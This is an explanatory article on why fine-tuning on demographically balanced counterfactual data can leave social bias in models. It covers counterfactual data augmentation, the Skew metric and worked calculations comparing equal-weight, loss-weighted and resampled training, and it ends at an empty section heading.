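# Why fine-tuning on a demographically balanced dataset can underperform when bias varies between examples

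## Balanced counterfactual data and how bias is measured

Social bias in a machine-learning model is a systematic association between a demographic attribute, such as gender, race or age, and a role or trait that does not depend on it. For example, a language model may refer to every nurse as "she", and an image-recognition model may label a woman in scrubs a nurse but a man in the same scrubs a doctor. A common remedy is to train the model a little further on a balanced dataset, in which each demographic group appears equally often with each role, trait or label. This tends to reduce the bias without removing it. Some researchers attribute the remaining bias to weighting every example equally during this training, even though the model's stereotypes are stronger for some examples than for others.

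### Where the association comes from

A pretrained model has learned from a very large collection of text or captioned images. A language model, for example, takes the start of a sentence and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. If the collection has many more nurses who are "she" than nurses who are "he", "she" is usually the right guess, and training makes the model more likely to predict it. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, treat social biases as a kind of spurious correlation, in which a model relies on a feature that occurs alongside a label without causing it, because doing so improves the model's score.

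Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, tracked gender bias during the training of a language model and a model for coreference resolution (working out which noun a pronoun such as "she" refers to). In both, bias grew as prediction error fell. The differences can be tiny for any one sentence. In one of their examples, a language model assigned "doctor" about 5% more probability after "He is a" than after "She is a", and "nurse" about 2% less.

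Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset that someone has picked for a purpose. It works by the same mechanism. For each example the model gets a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, summed over the words of that answer. For a one-word answer, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Ordinary training then lowers the average:

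average loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N

Here N is the number of examples, and each example's loss is weighted by 1/N. Equal-weight fine-tuning uses this weighting on a balanced dataset.

Loss weighting and resampling are two obvious ways to make some examples influence training more than others. Loss weighting multiplies each example's loss by its own factor. Resampling leaves the loss unchanged and changes how often each example appears, by repeating some and dropping others.

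### Balancing text by swapping words

For text the standard recipe is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which Lu and colleagues named and defined. They start from a dataset D of inputs x with correct answers y. An intervention c swaps each gendered word in x for its partner, "he" for "she" or "actor" for "actress". The answer y stays as it was, and the altered copy joins the original:

D′ = D ∪ { (c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D }

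Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) pairs "the woman cleaned the kitchen" with "the man cleaned the kitchen", and the model trains on both. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) call this the two-sided form in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, and still describe CDA as widely used. In the one-sided form, the model trains only on the altered sentences. A one-sided set is not strictly balanced. If the original had nine female nurses for every male one, the altered set has nine male nurses for every female one.

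Swapping gendered words without regard to context can produce nonsense. Lu and colleagues' word list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster" and "queen" with "king", so "bachelor of science" would become "spinster of science" and "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth". Their more careful version leaves a gendered word alone when it refers to a named person, and it uses part-of-speech tags to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". On one coreference model, this version cut the average bias across occupations by 66%, from 3.00 to 1.03 in units of the model's own scores, with no loss of accuracy.

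Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) noticed in *It's All in the Name* that the exception for named people can duplicate stereotypes. Suppose a text about Tom includes the sentence "He is a powerful executive." Because "he" refers to Tom, the sentence goes into the copy unchanged, and the augmented data contain it twice. They therefore swapped the names too, pairing the 2,500 most frequent first names of each gender in US Social Security records by how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one gender.

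They also proposed substituting text instead of duplicating it. In counterfactual data substitution, each document has a probability of one half of having its gendered words swapped, and only one version goes into the training set. The corpus keeps its original length and avoids the unusual statistics of a doubled text, where almost every word occurs an even number of times. However, the balance holds only on average, because a sentence's swapped counterpart may not appear in the training set.

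### Balancing images by generating them

Swapping a word doesn't work for photographs, so the large counterfactual image datasets rely on image generators. The generator should change only the person, but if the caption changes from a Hispanic female doctor to an Asian male doctor, it may well draw a different room too. Howard and colleagues addressed this with Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the generator's attention maps (which link each word of the caption to regions of the picture) from one image to the next, so that most of the scene stays the same.

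The SocialCounterfactuals dataset began with 260 occupations. Each caption combined an occupation with two attributes, drawn from six races, two genders and five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old, tattooed). This gave 54,080 captions, and generating 100 images for each produced 5.4 million images. The first filter used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to remove sets whose images did not fit their captions or did not resemble one another. It removed 93% of the sets. A second filter removed unsafe content, and a third removed sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes. This left 170,832 images of 158 occupations. In a hand-checked sample of images that varied race and gender, the third filter raised the share that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

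The generator was also biased. In the examples that Howard and colleagues inspected, it failed to produce an image of a male midwife or a male maid of any race. Neither job is in the final list of occupations, so the dataset is balanced partly because it omits some of the jobs that were hardest to balance.

SocialCounterfactuals covers only occupations. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, wanted a wider range and built CMSC, short for Counterfactual dataset with Multiple Social Concepts. It has 18 concepts in three groups: personality (such as "compassionate" and "belligerent"), responsibility (such as "weapon user", "family" and "earning money") and education (such as "good student" and "science"). The attributes are two genders, two ages and seven races. The construction runs as follows:

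1. Write a prompt for each concept, with blanks for race, gender and age.
2. Fill in gender and age, which gives four prompts per concept.
3. Generate 100 images from each of the four. Across 18 concepts this makes 7,200 images.
4. Redraw each image for all seven races with Prompt-to-Prompt.
5. Filter. CLIP scores remove images that do not fit the prompt, and three experts vote out poor or unsafe ones. If the images for one attribute turn out badly, the whole set goes, and concepts with too many good images lose the surplus.

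The last step removed about 80% of the images. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar process for training and test data and ended up with 48,134 training images and 12,019 test images.

*Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* states in its supplement that the images for a given concept vary only in the race, age and gender of the person. The paper's prompts contradict this for three of the 18 concepts, "middle school", "high school" and "university", which have separate prompts for young and old people. The young university student sits on a campus lawn with a laptop and books, while the old one has worn-out clothing and calloused hands. A model that labels those two pictures differently may be responding to the laptop rather than the person's age.

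### Skew

Counting the examples from each group shows whether a dataset is balanced, but checking whether a model treats the groups equally requires running it and comparing its outputs for each group. A perfectly balanced test set is useful for this comparison because any difference in the outputs must come from something other than the group counts in the test set.

Cheng and colleagues measure the lopsidedness with Skew, which Geyik and colleagues had introduced in 2019 for ranked search results. For an attribute a, such as "female", and a concept c, such as "nurse":

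Skew(a | c) = log( share of a among the examples the model labels c ÷ share of a among the examples that really are c )

Suppose half the nurses in a test set are women, but 80% of the images the model labels "nurse" show women. Skew is then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for women and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for men. A positive value means the model over-assigns the label to a group, a negative value means it under-assigns it, and zero means no bias by this measure.

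A dataset with 18 concepts and 11 attribute labels has 198 Skew values, which Cheng and colleagues condense into two. For each concept, they take the highest and lowest Skew across all groups. In the nurse example, with gender as the only attribute, these are 0.47 and −0.92. MaxSkew is the average of the highest values over all concepts, and MinSkew is the average of the lowest. For both, values closer to zero are better.

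Skew has an upper limit but no lower limit. When a concept is split evenly between two groups, Skew cannot exceed log(1/0.5) = 0.69, because a group's share of the model's labels cannot exceed 100%. With seven equal groups, the limit is log 7 = 1.95. If men were half the nurses in the data but only 1% of the people the model labels as nurses, their Skew would be −3.91. A MinSkew of −1.5 and a MaxSkew of 0.5 therefore do not show that under-assignment is three times as bad as over-assignment.

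Skew also doesn't measure accuracy. A model that labels only ten images "nurse", five of women and five of men, gets the ideal score of zero even if it has missed hundreds of nurses. Skew also depends on how the question is worded. Cheng and colleagues' prompt opens with "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and then asks which concept applies to the person. This wording is likely to encourage stereotyped answers, so their results are better read as a stress test than as an estimate of everyday behaviour.

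Skew is measured for groups, but loss weighting and resampling need a bias score for each example. Cheng and colleagues' debiasing method, counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD), looks up the Skew of each of the person's attributes for the given concept and uses the value furthest from zero. For a picture of a young white male nurse, CSD compares the values for "young", "white" and "male". All pictures of young white male nurses in the dataset get the same score, so "bias per example" means bias per combination of attributes and concept.

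Howard and colleagues used a version of MaxSkew to measure how much bias remains after fine-tuning on balanced data. They gave the model a neutral prompt such as "a construction worker" and looked at the mix of people in the images it ranked highest. Race and gender together give 12 groups, and they scored the top 12 images, so a score of zero requires each group to appear exactly once. Fine-tuning on balanced images lowered the average score on occupations held out of training from 1.02 to 0.77 for CLIP, and from 1.40 to 1.16 for ALIP, a similar model. Even 12 images drawn at random from a large balanced pool would score about 1.0 on average, so CLIP's 0.77 is weak evidence of remaining bias, while ALIP's 1.16 is harder to attribute to chance.

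### Some stereotypes are much stronger than others

A model's stereotypes probably vary in strength. Its training data shows some jobs almost always with one gender and others with a mix, and the model should associate a job with a gender more strongly when the data for that job is more one-sided.

Lu and colleagues found that bias varied by occupation. Their coreference model strongly associated "nurse", "therapist" and "flight attendant" with women, and "banker", "engineer" and "scientist" with men. Howard and colleagues found that bias also varied widely in all six image-and-text models they tested. One of their measures, NDKL, compares the mix of people down a ranked list of images with the desired mix, and is zero when the two match. For race and gender in OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, NDKL ranged from 0.31 for the least affected occupation to 2.04 for the most affected. The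 range in CLIP was narrower, from 0.24 to 0.76. The strength of one bias can also depend on another attribute. For example, CLIP's gender skew was nearly twice as large in images of Indian people as in images of Latinos.

The most quoted numbers for the argument about weights come from Cheng and colleagues' results for LLaVA-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Before any fine-tuning, its average MaxSkew on CMSC was 0.54, but the Skew of "old" for "belligerent" reached 1.6, about three times as high. They also mark "male" with "earning money" and "Southeast Asian" with "tool" as outliers in their comparison of the model before and after debiasing. They report that direct fine-tuning on balanced data lowered the average but did not solve the outlier problem. If that is right, it is what one would expect from a method that gives every example the same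 weight, regardless of how biased the model is on it.

The 1.6 is hard to accept at face value, however. CMSC has two age groups, which the supplement reports are balanced, so the value for "old" cannot exceed 0.69, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. A value of 1.6 would require old people to make up at most about 20% of the true "belligerent" images. The smaller LLaVA-7B's average MaxSkew over the education concepts is also too high. It is 3.98, about twice the maximum possible even with seven balanced races. Either the test sets are less balanced than reported or the calculation differs from the published formula, and Cheng and colleagues do not say which.

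The example also differs between versions of the paper. In the 2024 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 1.6 as the value for "old" with "weapon" after ordinary fine-tuning. In the conference version, it is the value for "old" with "belligerent" before fine-tuning. The prompts, the filtering and the fine-tuning data changed between versions, so both may be accurate reports of different experiments. Still, it would be unwise to rely much on the exact size of this outlier. Better evidence that bias is uneven comes from Lu and colleagues and from Howard and colleagues, who found large differences between occupations using other measures and models.

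## The argument against equal weights, tested by calculation

Cheng and colleagues think direct fine-tuning on balanced data falls short because it "assigns equal importance to instances receiving different social biases". They compare the problem to neutralising acidic water, which requires an alkali rather than more plain water. In this analogy, if a model associates nurses with women, training it on a balanced set of nurses is like adding plain water, and giving the male nurses extra weight is like adding the alkali.

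Cheng and colleagues act on this by keeping a single balanced dataset and adjusting it for each model. They measure the model's Skew for each group and use it to decide how often each example appears and how much its loss counts. They consider it impractical to collect a dataset with more male nurses than female ones, because different models may have different biases and a dataset that suits one model might not suit the next.

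They make this case in a few sentences. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model's stereotypes are strong for some examples and weak for others.
2. Removing a strong stereotype takes a larger change to the model than removing a weak one.
3. Equal-weight fine-tuning pushes equally hard on every example.
4. Fine-tuning has to stop before every stereotype is gone, because more of it would damage the model's other abilities.

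If all four are true, strong stereotypes will remain after training, and a method that pushes harder on the most biased examples will leave less bias for the same amount of training. We can fairly safely assume that stereotypes vary in strength, given the large differences between occupations. The claim that equal-weight training pushes equally hard on every example is wrong, but a weaker version of the argument still holds without it.

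### Balanced data with no limit on training

Suppose fine-tuning could continue indefinitely, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. In a set of counterfactual pairs, a man and a woman in otherwise identical pictures have the same label, so the model with the lowest loss gives both pictures the same probability of "nurse". Equal weights would then be enough, however biased the model was at the start.

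Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, accept this point but make a parallel argument about mathematical reasoning. They call uniform weighting "strictly principled" as statistical estimation but inefficient during training, because the model keeps receiving full-strength updates on problems it can already solve. Their method has the model try each problem twice, then multiplies the loss on that problem by one minus the model's success rate. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% before fine-tuning, 52.2% after ordinary training and 57.4% after weighted training. Since the weights never exceed 1, weighted training probably also changed the model less, and some of its advantage may come from that rather than from emphasizing the right problems.

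Fine-tuning can overwrite bias from pretraining, but some biases take far more data to overwrite than others. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one image model to classify people's gender and others to classify less gendered features, such as whether someone was wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned all of them to recognise other attributes in celebrity photos. The model pretrained on gender was usually more biased at first, but the difference disappeared with enough fine-tuning images. This took about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags, which are harder to see and were more closely linked to gender in the data.

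The same experiments give a reason to doubt that fine-tuning data must always be skewed against the bias. Wang and Russakovsky built a fine-tuning set of 1,024 images in which only 20% of the people with eyebags were women. The resulting model wrongly labeled men as having eyebags much more often than women, with a gap of 46 percentage points between the two error rates. Raising the women's share to 40% cut the gap to 5 points, with a small loss of accuracy. That share is still below half, so in this case removing most of the bias did not require data skewed the other way.

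If most of a model is frozen, balanced data may never bring it to the neutral solution, however long the training lasts. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, pretrained a model on faces in which old men and young women were over-represented. They then retrained only its last layer on equal numbers of men and women in both age groups, and the model still tended to label men "old" and women "young". In another experiment, they added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures used for pretraining, which made the model sensitive to the square. Fine-tuning every layer on data in which the square appeared at random removed this sensitivity, but fine-tuning only the last layer did not remove it completely.

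### Equal weights are not equal influence

Even in a short run, examples with equal weights do not have equal effects. Before a model produces a probability, it computes a raw score for each answer, called a logit. Training changes the parameters according to how sensitive the loss is to these scores. Let p be the probability of the correct answer and z its logit. Then:

- the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to p is −1/p
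- the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p)
- multiplying the two gives −(1 − p)

Each example therefore pushes up the logit of the correct answer with a gradient of size 1 − p. Keren, Sabato and Schuller (2016) derive this result in *Tunable Sensitivity to Large Errors in Neural Network Training* and conclude that an example's effect is proportional to the model's error on it. If a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a female nurse and 0.1 for a picture of a male nurse, the gradient from the picture of the male nurse is nine times as large. The loss already emphasises counter-stereotypical examples, without anyone measuring bias.

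The larger error on male nurses is enough to produce a larger correction, so the model doesn't need to recognise which attributes suffer the most bias. It therefore wouldn't matter if balanced data made those attributes hard to recognise, as Cheng and colleagues also suggest.

Whether this emphasis helps depends on the labels. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low probability can mean that the model has something to learn or that the training answer is bad, and ordinary fine-tuning corrects strongly in both cases. The paper reviews several methods that reduce the emphasis, including DFT, which weights each word by the model's probability for it. If the weight is simply p, the pull becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both the female nurse (p = 0.9) and the male nurse (p = 0.1). That would remove the extra pull from the examples that counter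 the stereotype, so a method designed to protect a model from bad labels could slow debiasing.

The built-in emphasis is limited because the pull cannot exceed 1, even though the loss can grow indefinitely. If the probability for a male nurse falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the model has become far more biased, but the pull rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. Frequency also matters. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that easy, common words are so numerous that they use up the training before the model learns the rarer ones that matter. Balancing the groups solves this problem between male and female nurses by making them equally numerous, but not within an answer such as "The person in this picture is a nurse", where only the last word carries the stereotype.

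Even if an example strongly influences training, the model may not learn to classify it correctly. *Mixing between the Cross Entropy and the Expectation Loss Terms* (2021) examines the images that a classifier got wrong late in its training. After 20 more passes through the data, the classifier got 38% of them right where the correct label had started with a probability above 0.2, but only 3% where it had started below 0.2. These were test images, which do not influence training, so the result shows that large errors are hard to fix but provides little evidence about how strongly to weight them.

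### Two stereotypes in a short training run

A very small model makes it possible to work out how these effects combine. It looks only at pictures of nurses, half of them women and half men, and its logit for "nurse" is

z = a + b·s, where s = +1 for women and s = −1 for men.

The number a is the model's general tendency to label these pictures "nurse", and b is the strength of the stereotype. When b is zero, the model treats both groups the same. The probability of "nurse" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Real models have billions of parameters and can give other answers, so this is an illustration and not a prediction about any of them.

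Take a = b = 1. The logit is 2 for women and 0 for men, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50. The standard formula for the gradient, found in textbooks such as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), is prediction minus target, times the feature, averaged over the examples. The target is 1 for every picture and the feature for b is s:

gradient for b = ½ [(0.88 − 1)(+1) + (0.50 − 1)(−1)] = 0.190

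Training moves b against the gradient, so one step with a learning rate of 1 (the learning rate scales the size of each step) would lower b by 0.190. The women's contribution raises b and the men's lowers it, but the men's is about four times as large.

The formula simplifies to half the difference between the two probabilities, so the step shrinks to zero as the groups become equal and never pushes the model towards the opposite bias. The comparison with plain water fails here because water only dilutes an acid, while balanced data actively push a biased model back towards neutral. A neutral buffer would be a closer comparison, since it draws an acidic solution towards neutral and not past it.

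We can now weight each group by its true share of the nurses divided by its share of the model's "nurse" labels. Cheng and colleagues use the same weight, e^(−Skew), but they count the labels the model picks, while we use its probabilities. Women make up 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50) = 64% of the expected labels and men 36%, so the weights are 0.50/0.64 = 0.78 for women and 0.50/0.36 = 1.38 for men. The step on b becomes −0.298, which is 57% larger. Some of the increase is faster training, because the weights average 1.08. If they are scaled to average 1, the step is 45% larger.

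The next table repeats the calculation for a weak stereotype and a very strong one, with a = 1 throughout. The percentages show the size of each step relative to the stereotype it has to remove.

| Stereotype b | P("nurse"), women | P("nurse"), men | Equal-weight step | Weighted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.020 (20% of b) | −0.027 (27% of b) |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | −0.190 (19% of b) | −0.298 (30% of b) |
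| 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 | −0.431 (14% of b) | −2.029 (68% of b) |

With equal weights, the step for b = 1 is about ten times as large as the step for b = 0.1. Because the stereotype is also ten times as large, both stereotypes shrink at almost the same proportional rate. After 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, the strong stereotype falls from b = 1 to 0.71 and the weak one from b = 0.1 to 0.07. If training stops there, the weak stereotype leaves a gap of only about two percentage points between the groups, while the model with the strong stereotype still gives "nurse" a probability of 0.90 for women and 0.69 for men.

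Longer training would help, but with diminishing returns. The same pictures also raise a, so both probabilities approach 1 and each example has less effect. Lowering b from 1 to 0.1, the weak stereotype's starting value, takes about 4,000 steps.

If the weights are recalculated at every step, 200 steps reduce b from 1 to 0.63 for the strong stereotype and from 0.1 to 0.06 for the weak one. Equal-weight training needs about 280 steps to bring the strong stereotype down to 0.63. Weighting therefore saves a useful amount of training here, mostly because it shifts weight from women to men within each case, which reduces both stereotypes faster. This is not quite the reason Cheng and colleagues give, since weighting moves little effort from the weak stereotype to the strong one.

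Their explanation fits the very strong stereotype better. With b = 3, the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.12 for men, so the pull from male nurses is already close to its maximum. The equal-weight step is 14% of the stereotype, while the weighted step is 68%, because each male nurse counts 4.6 times as much as in ordinary training. If a model has a few extreme stereotypes among many mild ones, weighting by bias could greatly affect the extreme ones. Weights that large also make training depend heavily on a few examples, which is risky if some of the labels are wrong.

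### Why the training has to be short

The argument for weighting would be much weaker if a developer could just train for 4,000 steps instead of 200. In the supplement to their 2024 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that higher learning rates reduced bias but damaged the model's general abilities. For Bunny-8B, an open model that answers questions about images, they raised the learning rate fiftyfold, from 0.0000001 to 0.000005. MinSkew on FairFace, a collection of photos balanced by race, improved from −1.07 to −0.86, but accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, fell from 65% to 41%. They chose the lower rate for Bunny to preserve its other abilities.

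The preprint reports the −1.07 figure for its own weighted method, so this test probably used weighting throughout. If so, weighting does not remove the trade-off between fairness and general ability, and at best it reduces more bias before the damage becomes unacceptable. The test varied the size of the steps but not their number, and many small steps might do less harm than the same number of large ones.

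The budget isn't fixed, either. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty when the model's predictions on unrelated text drift from the original model's. The method also trains the model away from stereotyped sentences and towards counter-stereotypical ones. Across four language models, it brought the overall stereotype score close to neutral, while a measure of general language ability fell by at most 1.4 points. The paper did not test whether such a penalty would let equal-weight training run for longer. If it did, equal weights could catch up with weighting, with little drawback beyond the extra computing time.

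### What the argument still needs

The argument holds for limited fine-tuning of a biased model if the starting bias is the main cause of the bias that remains, which isn't always the case. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) examined models that learn to rely on individual words when comparing two pieces of text. Reweighting the fine-tuning data to reduce the word patterns behind this reliance weakened the evidence of bias, but strong evidence remained on two of the datasets. Smaller networks trained from scratch on reweighted data were also biased, so pretraining could not fully explain the bias. These biases were not social, but a balanced set of photos could cause a similar problem if the pictures of men and women differed in some way that nobody had balanced.

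The argument also assumes that a stronger bias at the start means a stronger bias at the end. This is true in the small model, but Salman and colleagues found that adding the yellow square to more of the pretraining pictures made the original model more sensitive to it without clearly changing how much sensitivity remained after fine-tuning. Their result is a reason for caution more than a direct counterexample, because the fine-tuning data contained no yellow squares to counteract the bias.

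Finally, the weights have to change as the model does. If the weights in the example stayed at 0.78 for women and 1.38 for men after b reached zero, the men's examples would still influence training more, and the model would start to favour men. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes the general problem that class weights move the best achievable predictions away from the true probabilities. In Cheng and colleagues' method, the weights return to 1 as Skew approaches zero, but only if someone keeps measuring it. The researchers resample their data before each pass through it.

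Liu and colleagues show that training a model against a bias can overcorrect it. They measured how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to a counter-stereotypical one, with 50% as the ideal. Training Mistral-7B, an open language model, on counter-stereotypical sentences lowered its overall score from 65% to 48%, slightly past neutral. On the older GPT-2 Medium, the same recipe lowered the score for race from 61% to 48% but the score for gender only from 66% to 64%. The two biases had started at similar levels, so no one could have predicted from the starting scores alone how much correction each one needed. The researchers' own method checks each type of bias during training, and when a score drops below 50%, it swaps the sentences the model is learning with those it is unlearning.

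## Theory of loss weighting and resampling

If a developer wants pictures of male nurses to count twice as much as pictures of female nurses, they can either double the loss on those pictures or show them twice as often. On average, these do the same thing. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, in which each step draws one example or a small batch and moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i, and let kᵢ be its factor, with the factors averaging 1 over N examples. The expected gradient is then:

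- with weighting: the sum of (1/N) × (kᵢgᵢ), because every example is equally likely and its gradient is multiplied by kᵢ
- with resampling: the sum of (kᵢ/N) × gᵢ, because the example is kᵢ times as likely and its gradient is unchanged

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that resampling and loss weighting would be equivalent for models trained on several languages if every step used the whole dataset. Each sampling scheme would then have a matching set of loss weights that gave exactly the same training.

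Counter-stereotype debiasing uses both resampling and loss weighting. Their factors multiply, so sampling an example twice as often and doubling its loss has the same expected effect as quadrupling its loss.

### Why weighting is noisier

*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) tries to explain why resampling often works better than reweighting in practice, even though both have the same expected loss. It considers two groups, each with a share f of the data and a target share a, the influence it should have. Reweighting multiplies a group's loss by a/f, while resampling draws from the group with probability a.

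Suppose all the examples in a group have the same gradient, G₁ or G₂. For a single parameter, the variance of the gradient from one step to the next is:

resampling: a₁G₁² + a₂G₂² − (a₁G₁ + a₂G₂)²

weighting: (a₁²/f₁)G₁² + (a₂²/f₂)G₂² − (a₁G₁ + a₂G₂)²

The two formulas differ only in that weighting multiplies each group's squared gradient by an extra a/f, the group's weight. In An and colleagues' main example, the two groups make up 0.9 and 0.1 of the data, but their target shares are 0.4 and 0.6. The rare group therefore needs a weight of 6, and its coefficient is 0.6²/0.1 = 3.6 with weighting, compared with 0.6 with resampling. With weighting, nine steps out of ten use no examples from the rare group, and the remaining steps are six times the normal size.

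Weighting reduces the common group's coefficient from 0.4 to 0.18, so it would be the less noisy method overall if the common group's gradients were more than about 3.7 times as large as the rare group's. In debiasing, the rare group is more likely to have the larger gradients, because the examples that get extra weight are usually the ones the model gets most wrong, and those produce larger gradients.

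*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) also derives a lower variance for oversampling. Li, Xu and colleagues measured the difference in a translation model trained on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with resampling. The resampled model learned faster, but both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. In runs that paired Romanian with French, however, resampling drew so heavily on the small Romanian set that the model overfit it before it had finished learning French.

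### How large a learning rate each method can stand

Noise can also make training unstable. An and colleagues show this with a loss that has one parameter, θ, and two minima. The minimum at θ = −1 suits the common group and the lower minimum at θ = 1 suits the rare group, so training should settle at θ = 1.

Near θ = 1, only draws from the rare group move the parameter. With resampling, each of these draws multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. With weighting, it multiplies the distance by 1 − (a₂/f₂)η. Training is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which gives:

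resampling: η ≤ 2

weighting: η ≤ 2f₂/a₂ = 0.33

An and colleagues ran weighting and resampling at η = 0.5. With weighting, each draw from the rare group multiplies the parameter's distance from the minimum by 1 − 6 × 0.5 = −2, so the parameter lands on the other side, twice as far away. Starting from θ = 1.1, five such draws are enough to move it into the wrong valley, where it stays because the stability limit there is 4.5. With resampling, the parameter stayed near 1.

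A debiasing dataset usually starts out balanced, which makes a big difference. Suppose half the pictures of nurses show women and half show men, and the bias scores call for target shares of 0.3 for women and 0.7 for men. The next table applies the same formulas to both cases, listing the common group first in the unbalanced case and women first in the balanced one.

| | An and colleagues' example | Balanced set of nurses |
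|---|---|---|
| Target shares | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| Shares in the data | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Weights | 0.44 / 6 | 0.6 / 1.4 |
| Variance coefficients, weighting | 0.18 / 3.6 | 0.18 / 0.98 |
| Variance coefficients, resampling | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| Highest stable η at the deeper minimum, weighting | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| Highest stable η at the deeper minimum, resampling | 2 | 2 |

For men, the coefficient is 0.98 with weighting and 0.7 with resampling. For women, it is lower with weighting than with resampling. If the two groups' gradients are about the same size, the coefficients add up to 1.16 for weighting and 1.00 for resampling, compared with 3.78 and 1.00 in An and colleagues' example. Resampling still has an advantage, but that advantage is unlikely to determine whether debiasing works.

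With two equal groups, the gap cannot become very large, because a target share cannot exceed 1 and so a weight cannot exceed 2 if the weights average 1. Dividing the data into more groups allows more extreme weights. Cheng and colleagues' dataset has 28 combinations of gender, age and race for each concept. If these are equally common, one combination could in principle get a weight of 28, and noise would again be a serious problem.

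The two-valley loss is also a poor match for balanced debiasing data. In that loss, what is best for one group is useless to the other, but a model can label both male and female nurses correctly. As the model learns to do this, the gradients of both groups shrink, and so does the noise.

A lower learning rate removes the instability, but An and colleagues found that weighting could still fail in a long run. With V-shaped valleys and η = 0.12, their weighted run started near the better minimum and later jumped to the worse one, because the noise was much stronger in the rare group's valley and made that valley easier to leave. Their mathematical result describes where the parameter is likely to be after a very long time, so it is of little use for predicting what happens in a few passes through a dataset. Lower learning rates also help in a short run. With a rate ten times lower and ten times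 as many steps, the expected movement is about the same but the accumulated variance is ten times smaller.

The paper's experiments used small networks. One predicted which of a bank's customers would sign up for a deposit, with about eight refusals for every acceptance. Averaged over ten runs, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model scores a random acceptance above a random refusal) was 0.928 with ordinary training, 0.931 with weighting and 0.952 with resampling. All three used the default settings of Adam, a variant of SGD, so a learning rate chosen for weighting might have narrowed the gap between weighting and resampling.

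### One large step or several small ones

Even without random draws, a weight of 10 is not quite the same as ten copies. *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2010) proposes that an example with weight h should have the same effect as h ordinary appearances. Multiplying the gradient by h does not achieve this when h is large. With separate copies, each update would reduce the error before the next, but a single weighted step is based entirely on the original error. According to *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2023), the resulting update can go far beyond what the example requires.

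For example, suppose a model gives the correct label for a picture of a male nurse a probability of 0.5, and training updates the logit directly with a learning rate of 1. One step with a weight of 10 raises the logit from 0 to 5 and the probability to 0.99. Ten ordinary steps raise the logit to only 2.26 and the probability to 0.91. With a learning rate of 0.01, the logit reaches 0.0500 in one weighted step and 0.0494 in ten ordinary ones. At the low learning rates typical of fine-tuning, the difference between weighting an example and repeating it is too small to matter unless the weights are very large.

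### When weighting works better

Loss weighting can work better than resampling. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Changing the mixture to three parts knowledge and one part mathematics did not match both scores at once.

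This is probably because adding mathematics to a fixed budget leaves less room for everything else, whereas weighting increases the influence of one kind of example without removing any others. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model in which the two kinds of data depend on separate features, changing the mixture can never match the best weighting on both. In their proof, weighting gives each kind of data its own learning rate, while changing the mixture leaves both kinds sharing one.

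These were mostly single pretraining runs, where a larger share of mathematics brings in new text instead of repeating old text. Still, dropping data has the same drawback for a small set of counterfactual images. If a developer removes half of the images of female nurses, the model loses whatever variety they contained, while halving the loss on all of them keeps that variety.

The study also gives a reason not to assume that examples with high loss need more weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues' automatic method weights each kind of data in proportion to one over the square root of its loss. This increased the weight of mathematics, which had the lower loss, and did about as well as the best fixed weights. A debiasing method that emphasises the examples with the largest errors does the opposite. That might still be right, but the justification has to be that bias causes those errors.

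### Weights can fade as a model fits its data

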